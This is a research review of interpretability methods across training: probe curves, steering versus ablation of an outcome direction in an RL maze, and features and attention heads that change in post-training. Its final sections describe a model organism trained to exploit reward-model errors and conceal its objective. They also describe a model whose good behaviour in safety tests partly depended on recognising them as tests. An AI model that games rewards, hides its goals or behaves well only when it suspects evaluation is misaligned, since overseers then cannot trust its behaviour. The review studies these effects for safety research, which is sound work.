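A probe accuracy curve that starts near its maximum can't show when a model's use of a direction changed. Suppose one model begins to rely on a direction at step 5,000 and another at step 500,000. If probes score 0.95 on both from the untrained model onward, their curves look identical. The probe's "onset" is then step 0, so subtracting it from the onset of an ablation effect just gives the onset of the ablation effect. Xun's comparison has the same problem, because every probe already scored near 1 at the first checkpoint.

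Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished assistant with directions from six checkpoints. The earliest directions produced garbled text or had no consistent effect on how often the assistant refused requests. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed refusals predictably. This shows when the directions began to resemble one that affects the finished model. It doesn't show when the model started using such a direction, because earlier checkpoints may have represented harm along directions that later changed. Testing that would require ablating each checkpoint's own direction in that checkpoint.

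The starting accuracy depends on the task. Maruyama and Pace found that a direction for truthfulness, fitted to statements about cities, started much lower and improved gradually. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), OLMo 3 32B had to report where researchers had injected a disturbance into its activations. A probe found the location 37% of the time in the untrained model, against 11% with shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. The answers eventually reached 90%, so nearly all the later change was in the output.

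The order in which properties become readable may depend on the test sentences, even before a probe's accuracy reaches its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes for four properties at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and compared them with a classifier whose only input was which words each sentence contained.

| Property | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reached 70% |
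|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Correct syntax | 59% | 6,000 |

The probe could read a property earlier when the property was easier to guess from words alone. The first probe reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat. To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added increasing noise to the activations until the probe failed. The noise needed fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of this fall came from a change in the size of the activations. After correction for size, it rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

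## An outcome direction before and after reinforcement learning

Xun added directions to activations at successive checkpoints but never removed them, so those results couldn't show whether the models came to rely on the directions. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing an outcome direction in one language model, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own actions. After training, adding the direction changed the model's behaviour less than before, but removing it weakened the model's reaction to good or bad news more.

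### The functional welfare axis

The experiment follows up on *How's it going?*, in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models in mazes made of neutral emoji to learn how reward affects a model's activations when the task has no emotional content. In Han's summary of the paper, the model gains reward by reaching a ruler and loses reward by reaching a rolodex, while receipts mark the ordinary path. davidafrica's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, gives the rewards as +20 for the ruler, −10 for the rolodex and −0.1 per step.

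After training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. With $\bar a_+$, $\bar a_-$ and $\bar a_0$ for the rewarded, punished and neutral averages, the two reward vectors are

$$v_+ = \bar a_+ - \operatorname{mean}(\bar a_-,\bar a_0), \qquad v_- = \bar a_- - \operatorname{mean}(\bar a_+,\bar a_0)$$

These vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine as low as −0.947 in one layer. However, the way they are calculated pushes the cosine below zero. Without the neutral tile, $v_-$ would be exactly $-v_+$ whatever the model had learned, and even with it, three classes that all differed equally from one another would give a cosine of −0.5. Han's summary addresses this with a second version, which subtracts only the neutral average from each of the other two. Three equally different classes would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed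 in opposite directions.

Outside the maze, steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack excessively and refuse more requests. Steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues call the line between the two vectors a functional welfare axis. They use "functional welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going for a system's goals, judged by its behaviour, and make no claim about experience. Vectors taken from a trained model had similar effects on a model that had never been exposed to the maze, so they conclude that training uses an axis that already exists.

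In davidafrica's replication, the average cosine over the late layers of Qwen3-14B fell from +0.15 at step 100 to −0.86 at step 375. It was +0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached only −0.54, barely below the −0.5 expected for three equally different classes.

"Recruits" suggests that the trained model uses the axis to choose its moves, which neither the cosines nor the steering results can establish.

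### A wind that the model can't avoid

Li and colleagues built a text maze in which a model finds out in advance whether something good or bad will happen. The model has 15 moves, and for each one it sees its coordinates and the neighbouring tiles and answers with N, E, S or W. One symbol adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At some point a strong wind carries the model to one of these symbols, whatever move it chooses.

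In the announced version, the model gets a message three steps before the wind with the symbol where the wind will take it, while the unannounced version has no warning. The model plays each layout with a good and a bad wind, both announced and unannounced. Matching announced and unannounced runs use the same random draws, so they are identical until the announcement appears.

Li and colleagues fit the outcome direction by subtracting the activations after a bad wind from those after a good wind, averaging the differences over one set of layouts, and rescaling the result to length one. They then tested this direction on other layouts, at the moves before the wind. The experiment therefore tests whether the model uses its representation of an outcome when it responds to news that the outcome is coming.

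The wind is unavoidable, so this response can't prevent it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they study reactions to a cue, not attempts to avoid harm. The announcement still affects behaviour. In the original Qwen3-4B, its good and bad versions led to different moves 31.3% of the time, and removing the direction should reduce this natural effect.

### Adding changed moves, but removing left the announcement's effect

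In Qwen3-4B, the bad announcement moved the activation at layer 24 by about −3.4 along the outcome direction. Adding a displacement of that size changed 3.8% of moves (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 5.4%), while none of eight random directions changed more than 1%. At six times that size, the outcome direction changed about half of all moves, compared with 3% to 4% for random directions, which is a clear success by the usual standards of steering experiments.

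Li and colleagues then projected the direction out of the activation at the same layer and position. Good and bad announcements still led to different moves 30.3% of the time, so removing the direction eliminated only about 3% of the announcement's effect.

Removing the direction still changed 8.2% of moves, more than twice as many as adding the natural displacement, while removing a random direction changed about 0.5%. But a move can change without the model's response to the announcement changing. If the model would go east after either announcement, and goes north after both once the direction is removed, two moves have changed but the model still moves the same way after both announcements. Counting changed moves would therefore have made the direction look important to the model's response to the announcement, when it contributed very little.

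Some of the moves may have changed because ablation also removed a part of the activation unrelated to the announcement. This part was so large in Gemma-3-4B that removing it changed roughly half of all moves. For that model, Li and colleagues instead reset the direction's strength to its average on the same turn without an announcement. This reduced the announcement's effect by roughly 12%, from about 0.51 to 0.45, while resetting a random direction left it near 0.51. The base version of Qwen3-4B was therefore an especially clear case of a direction that could steer a model even though the model did not depend on it much.

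Redundancy could explain the gap. The announcement is still in the transcript, so later layers can attend to it again and restore the missing information. Li and colleagues intervened only at the position where the model chooses its next move, which does not prevent this.

Adding the direction could also have activated a dormant pathway, although *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats this as less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a method trained to find directions with large effects can find one that changes the output more than replacing the whole activation does. This happens when the rest of the activation would have counteracted the change. Li and colleagues computed their direction as an average difference and didn't train it to change moves, so they avoided this source of exaggeration.

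Steering also had a smaller effect at natural strength than at six times that strength. Adding the displacement produced by a bad announcement changed 3.8% of moves, while switching between good and bad announcements changed 31.3%. The two figures use different comparisons, but the direction seems to account for only a small part of the announcement's effect.

### Removal at three layers

Han and colleagues hadn't released their trained checkpoints, so Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B themselves with the released code and settings. The average reward rose from about −40 in the first ten steps to about −4 in the ten steps before the checkpoint they used. The lowest cosine between the two reward vectors fell from −0.573 to −0.948, almost exactly what Han and colleagues had reported, so the trained model in the comparison had clearly undergone the geometric change.

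For the main removal test, Li and colleagues fitted an outcome direction at each of layers 18, 22 and 24. They used runs without an announcement, in which a message after the wind stated the change in score. At each decision before the wind, they replaced the activation $h$ with

$$h-(d\cdot h-\mu_t)\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction and $\mu_t$ is its average strength on that turn when there was no announcement. This removes the announcement's influence on the direction but leaves its usual strength in place. As a control, they subtracted the same amounts along three random directions perpendicular to $d$.

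They measured the difference between the model's probabilities for the four moves after a good announcement, $p$, and after a bad one, $q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{m\in\{N,E,S,W\}}|p_m-q_m|$$

If the announcements give the same probabilities, the result is 0. If a bad announcement shifts 20 percentage points of probability from north to east and changes nothing else, the result is 0.20. This measure can detect a change in the probabilities even when the most likely move stays the same.

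| Removal at three layers | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the announcement, intact model | 0.2387 | 0.1125 | falls by 53% |
| Reduction after removing the direction | 0.0042 | 0.0217 | grows 5.2-fold |
| Reduction as a share of the intact effect | 1.8% | 19.3% | grows 11-fold |
| Reduction beyond the random controls | 0.0097 | 0.0217 | grows 2.2-fold |

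The increase in the direction's share from 1.8% to 19.3% looks much larger than the change in the absolute figures because the denominator, the announcement's total effect, more than halved. If the direction's contribution had stayed at 0.0042 while the rest of the announcement's effect fell from 0.2345 to 0.0908, its share would still have risen to 4.4%. The direction's own contribution seems to have grown as well.

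Accounting for the controls reduces the apparent growth again. In the base model, removing random directions slightly increased the difference between announcements, by about 0.0055. Compared with those controls, removing the outcome direction already had an effect of 0.0097 before training, and a little more than twice that after training. As a share of the intact effect, the controlled figure rose from 4.1% to 19.3%, nearly fivefold.

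Even the increase in the absolute reduction is uncertain, because the confidence intervals before and after training overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Li and colleagues tested both models on the same layouts, so a confidence interval for the change itself would be more informative than comparing the two intervals.

### Steering became weaker as removal mattered more

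The one-layer tests show a similar increase in the effect of removal, together with a decline in the effect of steering:

| One-layer tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ between announcements | 31.3% | 19.2% |
| Moves changed by adding the natural displacement | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Moves changed by adding six times as much | about 50% | 7.0% |
| Share of the announcement's effect lost on removal | 3.0% | 11.8% |

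Measured by steering alone, the direction would have appeared to lose most of its influence. Steering probably had less effect after training because the model favored its best move more strongly. Suppose that the best move leads the next one by 0.5 logits before training and by 3 logits afterwards. Steering that narrows this lead by 0.6 logits would change the model's choice before training but not after.

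The same decisiveness should also make it harder for removal to change the model's probabilities, so it can't easily explain why the absolute reduction grew. This makes the evidence for greater dependence somewhat stronger. The decisiveness does help explain why the announcement's own effect became smaller.

A probe would also have missed the change, because the AUROC for distinguishing good from bad outcomes hardly moved, from 0.671 to 0.662. When Li and colleagues used a direction fitted after the wind to distinguish good from bad announcements before the wind, the AUROC fell from 0.769 to 0.656. The direction became worse at distinguishing the announcements while the model's response to them came to depend more on the direction.

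### How the trained model chose its moves

In the base model, the direction carried information about the announced outcome that could influence moves, but the model's response to the announcement mostly did not depend on the direction. After training, the response was smaller, and removing the direction at the three tested layers reduced it by about a fifth.

After training, the direction was also more closely related to how much reward the model could still expect. Li and colleagues calculated the remaining return, the points still to come in each maze, and predicted it from the model's position, progress and activations. In runs that reported only the landing coordinates, the outcome direction accounted for 3% of the explained variance before training and 38% afterwards. This supports the view that training linked the direction to the value of the model's situation.

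Training may have changed where the model uses the information rather than how much it relies on it. If the base model used the same information at layer 15 or at an earlier token, the tests at layers 18, 22 and 24 could have missed this. Training would then have moved the computation into the tested layers, which would look like an increase in dependence. Removing the direction at every layer and position after the announcement would help distinguish these possibilities, although it would also disturb more of the model.

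Li and colleagues fitted the direction again after training, so the trained model may depend on a different direction from the original. Removing the original direction from the trained model would more directly test the claim that reinforcement learning recruits an existing axis.

The two models also reached different positions in the maze. After training, the model often moved back and forth between two tiles. It followed the same sequence of moves with and without an announcement in 68% of matched pairs, up from 30%. Some of the change in the removal effect may come from these different situations. Li and colleagues could separate this cause from changes in the model itself by giving both models the same recorded histories.

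The removal comparison comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues trained another copy with smaller batches and a longer learning-rate schedule, but did not run the removal test on it. In that copy, reward improved less, and the direction accounted for only 9% of the explained variance in remaining return. The size of the change may therefore depend heavily on the training settings, in addition to any random variation between runs.

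Testing only before and after training also doesn't show when the model's dependence on the direction changed. The cosine between the reward vectors had reached about −0.95 by step 50 of the main run and then levelled off. Removing the direction at the saved checkpoints would show whether the model's dependence on it also levelled off around then, or whether the vectors became opposed before the model began to use them. Other studies of reinforcement learning have compared features and heads in the same way.

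### The same outcome with a different history

These results don't settle what the direction represents. If it represented only whether an outcome was good or bad, it should give similar results whether or not the outcome had been announced beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a direction on announced outcomes and using it to classify unannounced ones. In both cases, a message after the wind stated that the model had gained or lost 15 points. The models could correctly report whether their score had gone up or down, so they had processed the message correctly.

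They measured how much of the direction's accuracy above chance carried over:

$$\text{retained excess}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{transfer}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{same}}-0.5}$$

In the base model, the direction's AUROC was 0.830 on announced outcomes and 0.580 on unannounced ones, so only 24% of its accuracy above chance carried over. After training, the AUROCs were 0.890 and 0.654, and 40% carried over. Changing the message from a number to words had little effect, with the direction keeping 87% of its accuracy above chance before training and 97% afterwards. So the poor transfer to unannounced outcomes wasn't just due to fitting the direction to a particular wording.

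Li and colleagues also edited completed transcripts, swapping the good and bad announcements but keeping every recorded move and later observation the same. In this version, the message after the wind gave only the landing coordinates. In the base model, the swap eliminated and slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn later. After training, it still eliminated 70% of the difference. Swapping the landing coordinates instead eliminated only 18% before training and 19% afterwards.

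The announcement may have mattered so much in this test because the coordinates alone don't indicate whether the outcome was good. The comparison with explicit score messages is therefore better evidence that the direction depends on the history of the outcome. The direction could partly track expectation, memory of the announced symbol, or the difference between a predicted and an unexpected event. Training made the direction transfer better between histories, but the history still mattered.

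Some welfare interpretations are still consistent with this. A person who has been expecting good news may react differently from someone who receives it without warning, so expectation could be part of the state that the direction measures. The evidence counts against the simpler reading that the direction gives one value for how good the final outcome was. A larger effect from removing the direction doesn't show which reading is correct, because a model can come to depend on a representation of expectation just as it can on a representation of value.

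*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a similar problem about emotion directions in Anthropic's models. A direction labelled "desperation" may track situations where the model has few options left, rather than an emotion, because people often describe such situations with words for desperation. In one earlier experiment, steering with that direction increased cheating without making the model's text sound desperate. Peiris proposes comparing emotion directions with dictionary features on the same episodes to see which track the behaviour when the two explanations conflict.

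This uncertainty matters for research on model welfare. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* proposes the strength of the axis as one of several measures of welfare, but warns that an intervention could raise this reading by making the model worse at recognising failure. Li and colleagues' results add another difficulty, because two runs with the same final score could give different readings if the model had advance notice in only one of them.

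## Features and heads that change in post-training

The maze experiment tracked one direction through one reinforcement learning run. Other studies have searched all of a model's features or attention heads for the ones that change during post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. The goal is to learn whether post-training builds new mechanisms or gives existing ones more influence.

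Ablation could help show whether post-training built a mechanism or reused an existing one. Removing the parts that make up the mechanism from the original model should hurt performance on the task if the mechanism already supported it, and should do little if post-training built the mechanism. But most of these studies measured activity at many checkpoints and ran ablations only on the final model, so they often show that a component's activity changed and that the component matters in the final model, but not that its influence changed.

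### Imitating answers or reinforcing them

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on example answers written by people or a stronger model, so it learns to imitate every step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

Several of these studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question. An answer with reward $R_i$ then gets the weight

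$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore reinforce success only when the model already succeeds occasionally, which makes it plausible that GRPO mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. Small changes can still add up over thousands of steps to something the original model couldn't do.

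### A frozen dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO and saved it every 50 steps, from step 0 to step 600. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints, then freezes it. Each dictionary entry keeps the same direction throughout, and its strength depends only on the checkpoint's own activations, whereas a crosscoder's entries share one strength across checkpoints. Because the directions are fixed, a feature that rotates during training will seem to fade. The dictionary also left 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, so it could have missed many changes.

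Du and colleagues calculated each feature's drift, its average strength at the last checkpoint minus its average strength at the first. About ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps, while those that became less active responded to connecting text and to the objects and units in the problem. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, the layer they studied most. These sizes are hard to interpret because another table in the paper gives a drift of 0.47 for one feature.

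Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the total increase in activity came before step 50. Their checkpoints were 50 steps apart, so most of the increase happened between the first two, and the data can't show whether it was gradual, as they describe it, or sudden. Saving the model every few steps at the beginning would have helped more than the eleven later checkpoints.

Drift measures how much a feature's activity changes, which can differ from how much its influence changes. Like the length of a decoder vector, drift can grow while the ablation effect shrinks. It can also be zero when influence has changed. Suppose a feature stays at a strength of 0.3 while the output's response to each unit of it rises from 1 to 4. The feature's influence has quadrupled, but a list of changed features based on drift would omit it.

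### Better formatting and better arithmetic

The reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag or box, so a model could earn more reward either by solving more problems or by formatting its solutions properly. Du and colleagues measured the two separately. They also added the directions of the amplified features to the original model at layer 27.

| | Original model | With the directions added | After reinforcement learning |
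|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Right answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Used the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement came from formatting. In one example, the original model correctly calculated that the answer was 7 but left out the tag, while the trained model did nearly the same arithmetic and included the tag. Adding the directions to the original model reproduced this improvement, but adding random directions did not. This is good evidence that the original model could already respond to these directions, but this steering result doesn't show that the trained model relies on them.

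The paper's ablations concern other features. Du and colleagues used four criteria to select a set of features that seemed to support arithmetic, then removed the set from the trained model. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and from 20.8% to 11.7% on the harder MATH-500. Removing random sets of the same size, or a separate set of formatting features, had almost no effect. The random sets are a useful control, but the formatting set is less informative because a measure that ignores formatting would miss most of the damage from removing formatting features.

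These ablations show that the trained model depends on the arithmetic features, but not that reinforcement learning increased this dependence, because Du and colleagues report no ablation of the same set in the original model or at the checkpoints in between. The dependence may have grown, since these features stayed active while the trained model wrote an answer but faded in the original model. Forcing them to stay active in the original model raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from training, so other changes also mattered. The ablation effect ranged from 12 points on GSM8K in the main test to between 34 and 37 in a comparison of four training algorithms.

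Du and colleagues also looked for problems that only the trained model could solve. In a related maths model, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained version got right and the original version got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the original version solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. For these problems, training made solutions more likely that the original model could already produce. The two models might still reach the same answer in different ways, so this result doesn't show whether the trained model uses a mechanism the original already had. A longer run of 2,000 further steps did raise accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest improvement in reasoning.

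### Feature rankings under two kinds of training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, directly compared the two kinds of post-training by training two copies of each original model on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy imitated a larger model's full solutions, and the other learned by GRPO from whether its final answers were right. They saved each copy at five points and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with its original model.

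Shi and colleagues ranked features by relative decoder norm, which is the tuned model's share of the combined length of a feature's two decoder vectors. They mean this share when they write that reinforcement learning keeps reordering the "importance" of features. The share doesn't measure the effect of ablating a feature, and a feature with a share of 0.5 can still be essential to both models.

During supervised fine-tuning, many of the 50 highest-ranked features stayed in the top 50 from one checkpoint to the next, but almost none did during reinforcement learning until near the end. Shi and colleagues conclude that the set of features quickly becomes fixed in fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning keeps exploring.

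Noise could produce the same contrast. Fine-tuning created many features with shares above 0.8, but reinforcement learning created very few extreme ones. If the top 50 features after reinforcement learning all had shares between 0.60 and 0.62, and retraining the crosscoder shifted each share by about 0.02, the top 50 would change with each retraining, even if the model had stopped learning. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint would show how much turnover comes from noise alone. Shi and colleagues also don't explain how they matched features between the separately trained crosscoders.

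The two copies also differed in learning rate, which was 50 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. That difference alone could explain why fine-tuning changed more features and changed them sooner.

Even a share close to 1 is weak evidence that a feature is new. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink an entry's decoder vector for the original model to nearly zero even when that model also represents the concept, for example because other entries already describe it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments in which features exclusive to one model tended to be active on more text and to mix several meanings, which makes it harder to tell what, if anything, the model gained.

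### Questions chosen because the models disagree

Shi and colleagues ran interventions on the final models. Reinforcement learning on maths had also improved scores on general-knowledge tests, and they wanted to find the features responsible. For each of five tests, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and looked for features more active in the trained model. Fifty features met their threshold on all five tests in the Qwen3-4B pair, and 16 in the Qwen2.5-7B pair.

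With these features set to zero, the trained models no longer correctly answered 14% to 46% of the questions. Setting the features to a high value made the original models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The features also affected results on two tests that Shi and colleagues had not used to select them.

The choice of questions exaggerates both results. Because the trained model starts at 100% on them and the original model at 0%, any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. If an intervention made the original model guess at random among four options, it would get about 25% right. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 12.5% on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, is well below that, but its gain of 55.6% on SciQ, which also has four options, is too large to explain by guessing. On PIQA, one of the two new tests, the gains were 28% and 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing between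 two options.

The paper reports no control that ablates random features of the same number and strength, so it is unclear how much of each effect is specific to the chosen features. Accuracy on these questions also can't show a change in influence, because the original model answers none of them correctly and ablation can't lower its score. Measuring the logit difference in both models would avoid that problem.

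### Attention heads that appear after training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the strongest case that post-training creates new mechanisms. They traced circuits in models before and after post-training, scoring connections with integrated gradients, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit.

Park and colleagues identified the attention heads in the circuit every 100 steps as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was post-trained. Supervised fine-tuning added many heads, about half of them by step 100, and most stayed. GRPO added fewer, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. They interpret this pattern as a search that adds heads and then drops the unhelpful ones, but heads whose scores hover around the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit would produce the same pattern. In a Llama model, GRPO added many more heads after step 500, so the contrast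 between the two methods may not hold across models.

Differences in the prompts could also make a head look new. For each model, Park and colleagues used that model's own style of answer as the normal text and the other model's style as the corrupted version. A head that responds to the reasoning model's style could therefore enter the circuit because the text changed, even if its weights did not. Tracing both models on both kinds of text would separate the effects of the text from those of training.

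### When removing reasoning heads raises the score

Park and colleagues zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They compared the emergent "reasoning" heads, heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from circuits for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

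| Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | | | | |
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| Original model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
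| TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent reasoning heads lowered all four scores, as expected if the model uses them to reason. But removing the original model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores further, and removing the TriviaQA heads reduced every score to zero. The smaller model needed some of these heads, but the results don't show that its reasoning depends specifically on the emergent ones.

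In the larger model, removing the reasoning heads raised three scores and lowered one. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads may confuse the model, but removing the original model's heads raised the AIME 2024 score by the same amount, and removing the TriviaQA heads raised both AIME scores. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four questions. Much of that rise could be sampling noise, since the models chose their tokens partly at random.

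The larger model may also have had other heads that could do the same work. Alternatively, self-repair, which can grow during fine-tuning, may have hidden the damage. The 7-billion-parameter results therefore count against the claim that the model's reasoning depends on these heads, but they don't prove that the heads are useless.

The choice of ablation method weakens the claim further. In a pilot on the smaller model, Park and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero. The AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they did this to five reasoning heads or to five of the original model's heads. They concluded that mean ablation distinguished the two groups poorly and chose zero ablation. But the two groups may have mattered equally. Preferring the method that shows a difference makes it more likely that the difference comes from zeroing the outputs. Park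 and colleagues do say that their results are evidence only of what happens when a head is completely removed.

### Heads that already mattered in the original model

For the heads that appeared during supervised fine-tuning, Park and colleagues come close to properly comparing ablation effects over training. Removing about ten of these heads sharply lowered performance at every checkpoint they tested, often to nearly zero. When scores are that low, a trend across checkpoints can't be detected. Removing fewer heads, or measuring the log-probability of a correct solution, would have been more informative.

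Park and colleagues also partially ablated heads in the original model, before post-training. They halved the output of heads that had appeared after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. The AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, or from four correct answers to one, while the AMC score rose from 38.5 to 42.1 and the MATH-500 score from 56 to 63. The AIME result alone would be too noisy to trust, but together the changes suggest that the heads already affected the original model's answers. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that emergent heads are negligible before post-training.

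A head that falls below a circuit's cut-off can still matter, so the evidence fits a change in how much existing heads contribute at least as well as it fits the creation of new ones. Park and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model to keep track of objects mainly strengthened mechanisms it already had. The two sets of results may be more similar than that contrast suggests.

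### Old neurons with new triggers

A mechanism can be partly new, because it has an input side and an output side. A neuron in an MLP adds a vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Fine-tuning can leave this vector almost unchanged but make the neuron respond to different text. For example, a neuron that already promotes insulting words might come to respond to a harmless code phrase. Fine-tuning would then have connected the phrase to an effect the neuron already had.

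*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) gives some reason to treat neurons as units with a stable output. Its experiments include switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. The paper reports that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

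The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had learned hidden triggers, broad misbehaviour after narrow training, or traits passed on through apparently unrelated data. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. It also reports that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous facts appear to hide the facts instead of removing them.

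Reuse concerns where a neuron's function came from, not how much influence the neuron has. A neuron could keep its function while its influence grows, shrinks or stays the same, and the only way to tell is to switch it off in both versions of the model on the same text. The models in this case study also learned narrow behaviours from specialised data, which tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Reuse may be harder to detect after ordinary post-training, which mixes many tasks.

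### Concealment at three stages of training

Researchers can also study what each stage of post-training adds by using models deliberately trained to deceive. Anthropic built one by first training a model on generated documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit.

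*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* applied a public sparse autoencoder to an open model of this kind to compare replies that hid the model's objective with replies that admitted it. Forty-three features differed after correction for the number of features tested. Some seemed to come from the deceptive training, while others reflected language patterns already present in the original model that training amplified. The difference disappeared when the analysis averaged over the whole conversation instead of only the model's replies.

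A follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, compared the model after training on the documents, after training to exploit the errors, and after further training against attempts to make it reveal its objective. Features associated with deflecting questions appeared only at the last stage.

This comparison measures feature activity, which could differ between stages because the model's own replies differ. Writing an evasive reply will activate features that respond to evasive text, whether or not those features caused the evasion, and the model may have written little evasive text at the earlier stages. Giving all three versions the same written replies would show whether the features themselves had changed. Ablating the features at the last stage and counting how often the model then confessed would test whether concealment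 depends on them.

### Suppressing suspicion of a test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) examines whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The researchers compared the activity of dictionary features early and late in post-training. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those that became more active on tests of harmful behaviour. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, and suppressing random features had less effect.

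The features became more active during training, but the suppression experiment measured their influence in only one snapshot of the model. These results make it plausible, but don't establish, that the model's good behaviour came to depend more on suspicion. An early snapshot might have depended on the same features just as much, even though they were less active. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the features in both snapshots, with random features as a control in each, on scenarios that leave both snapshots room to misbehave more often.
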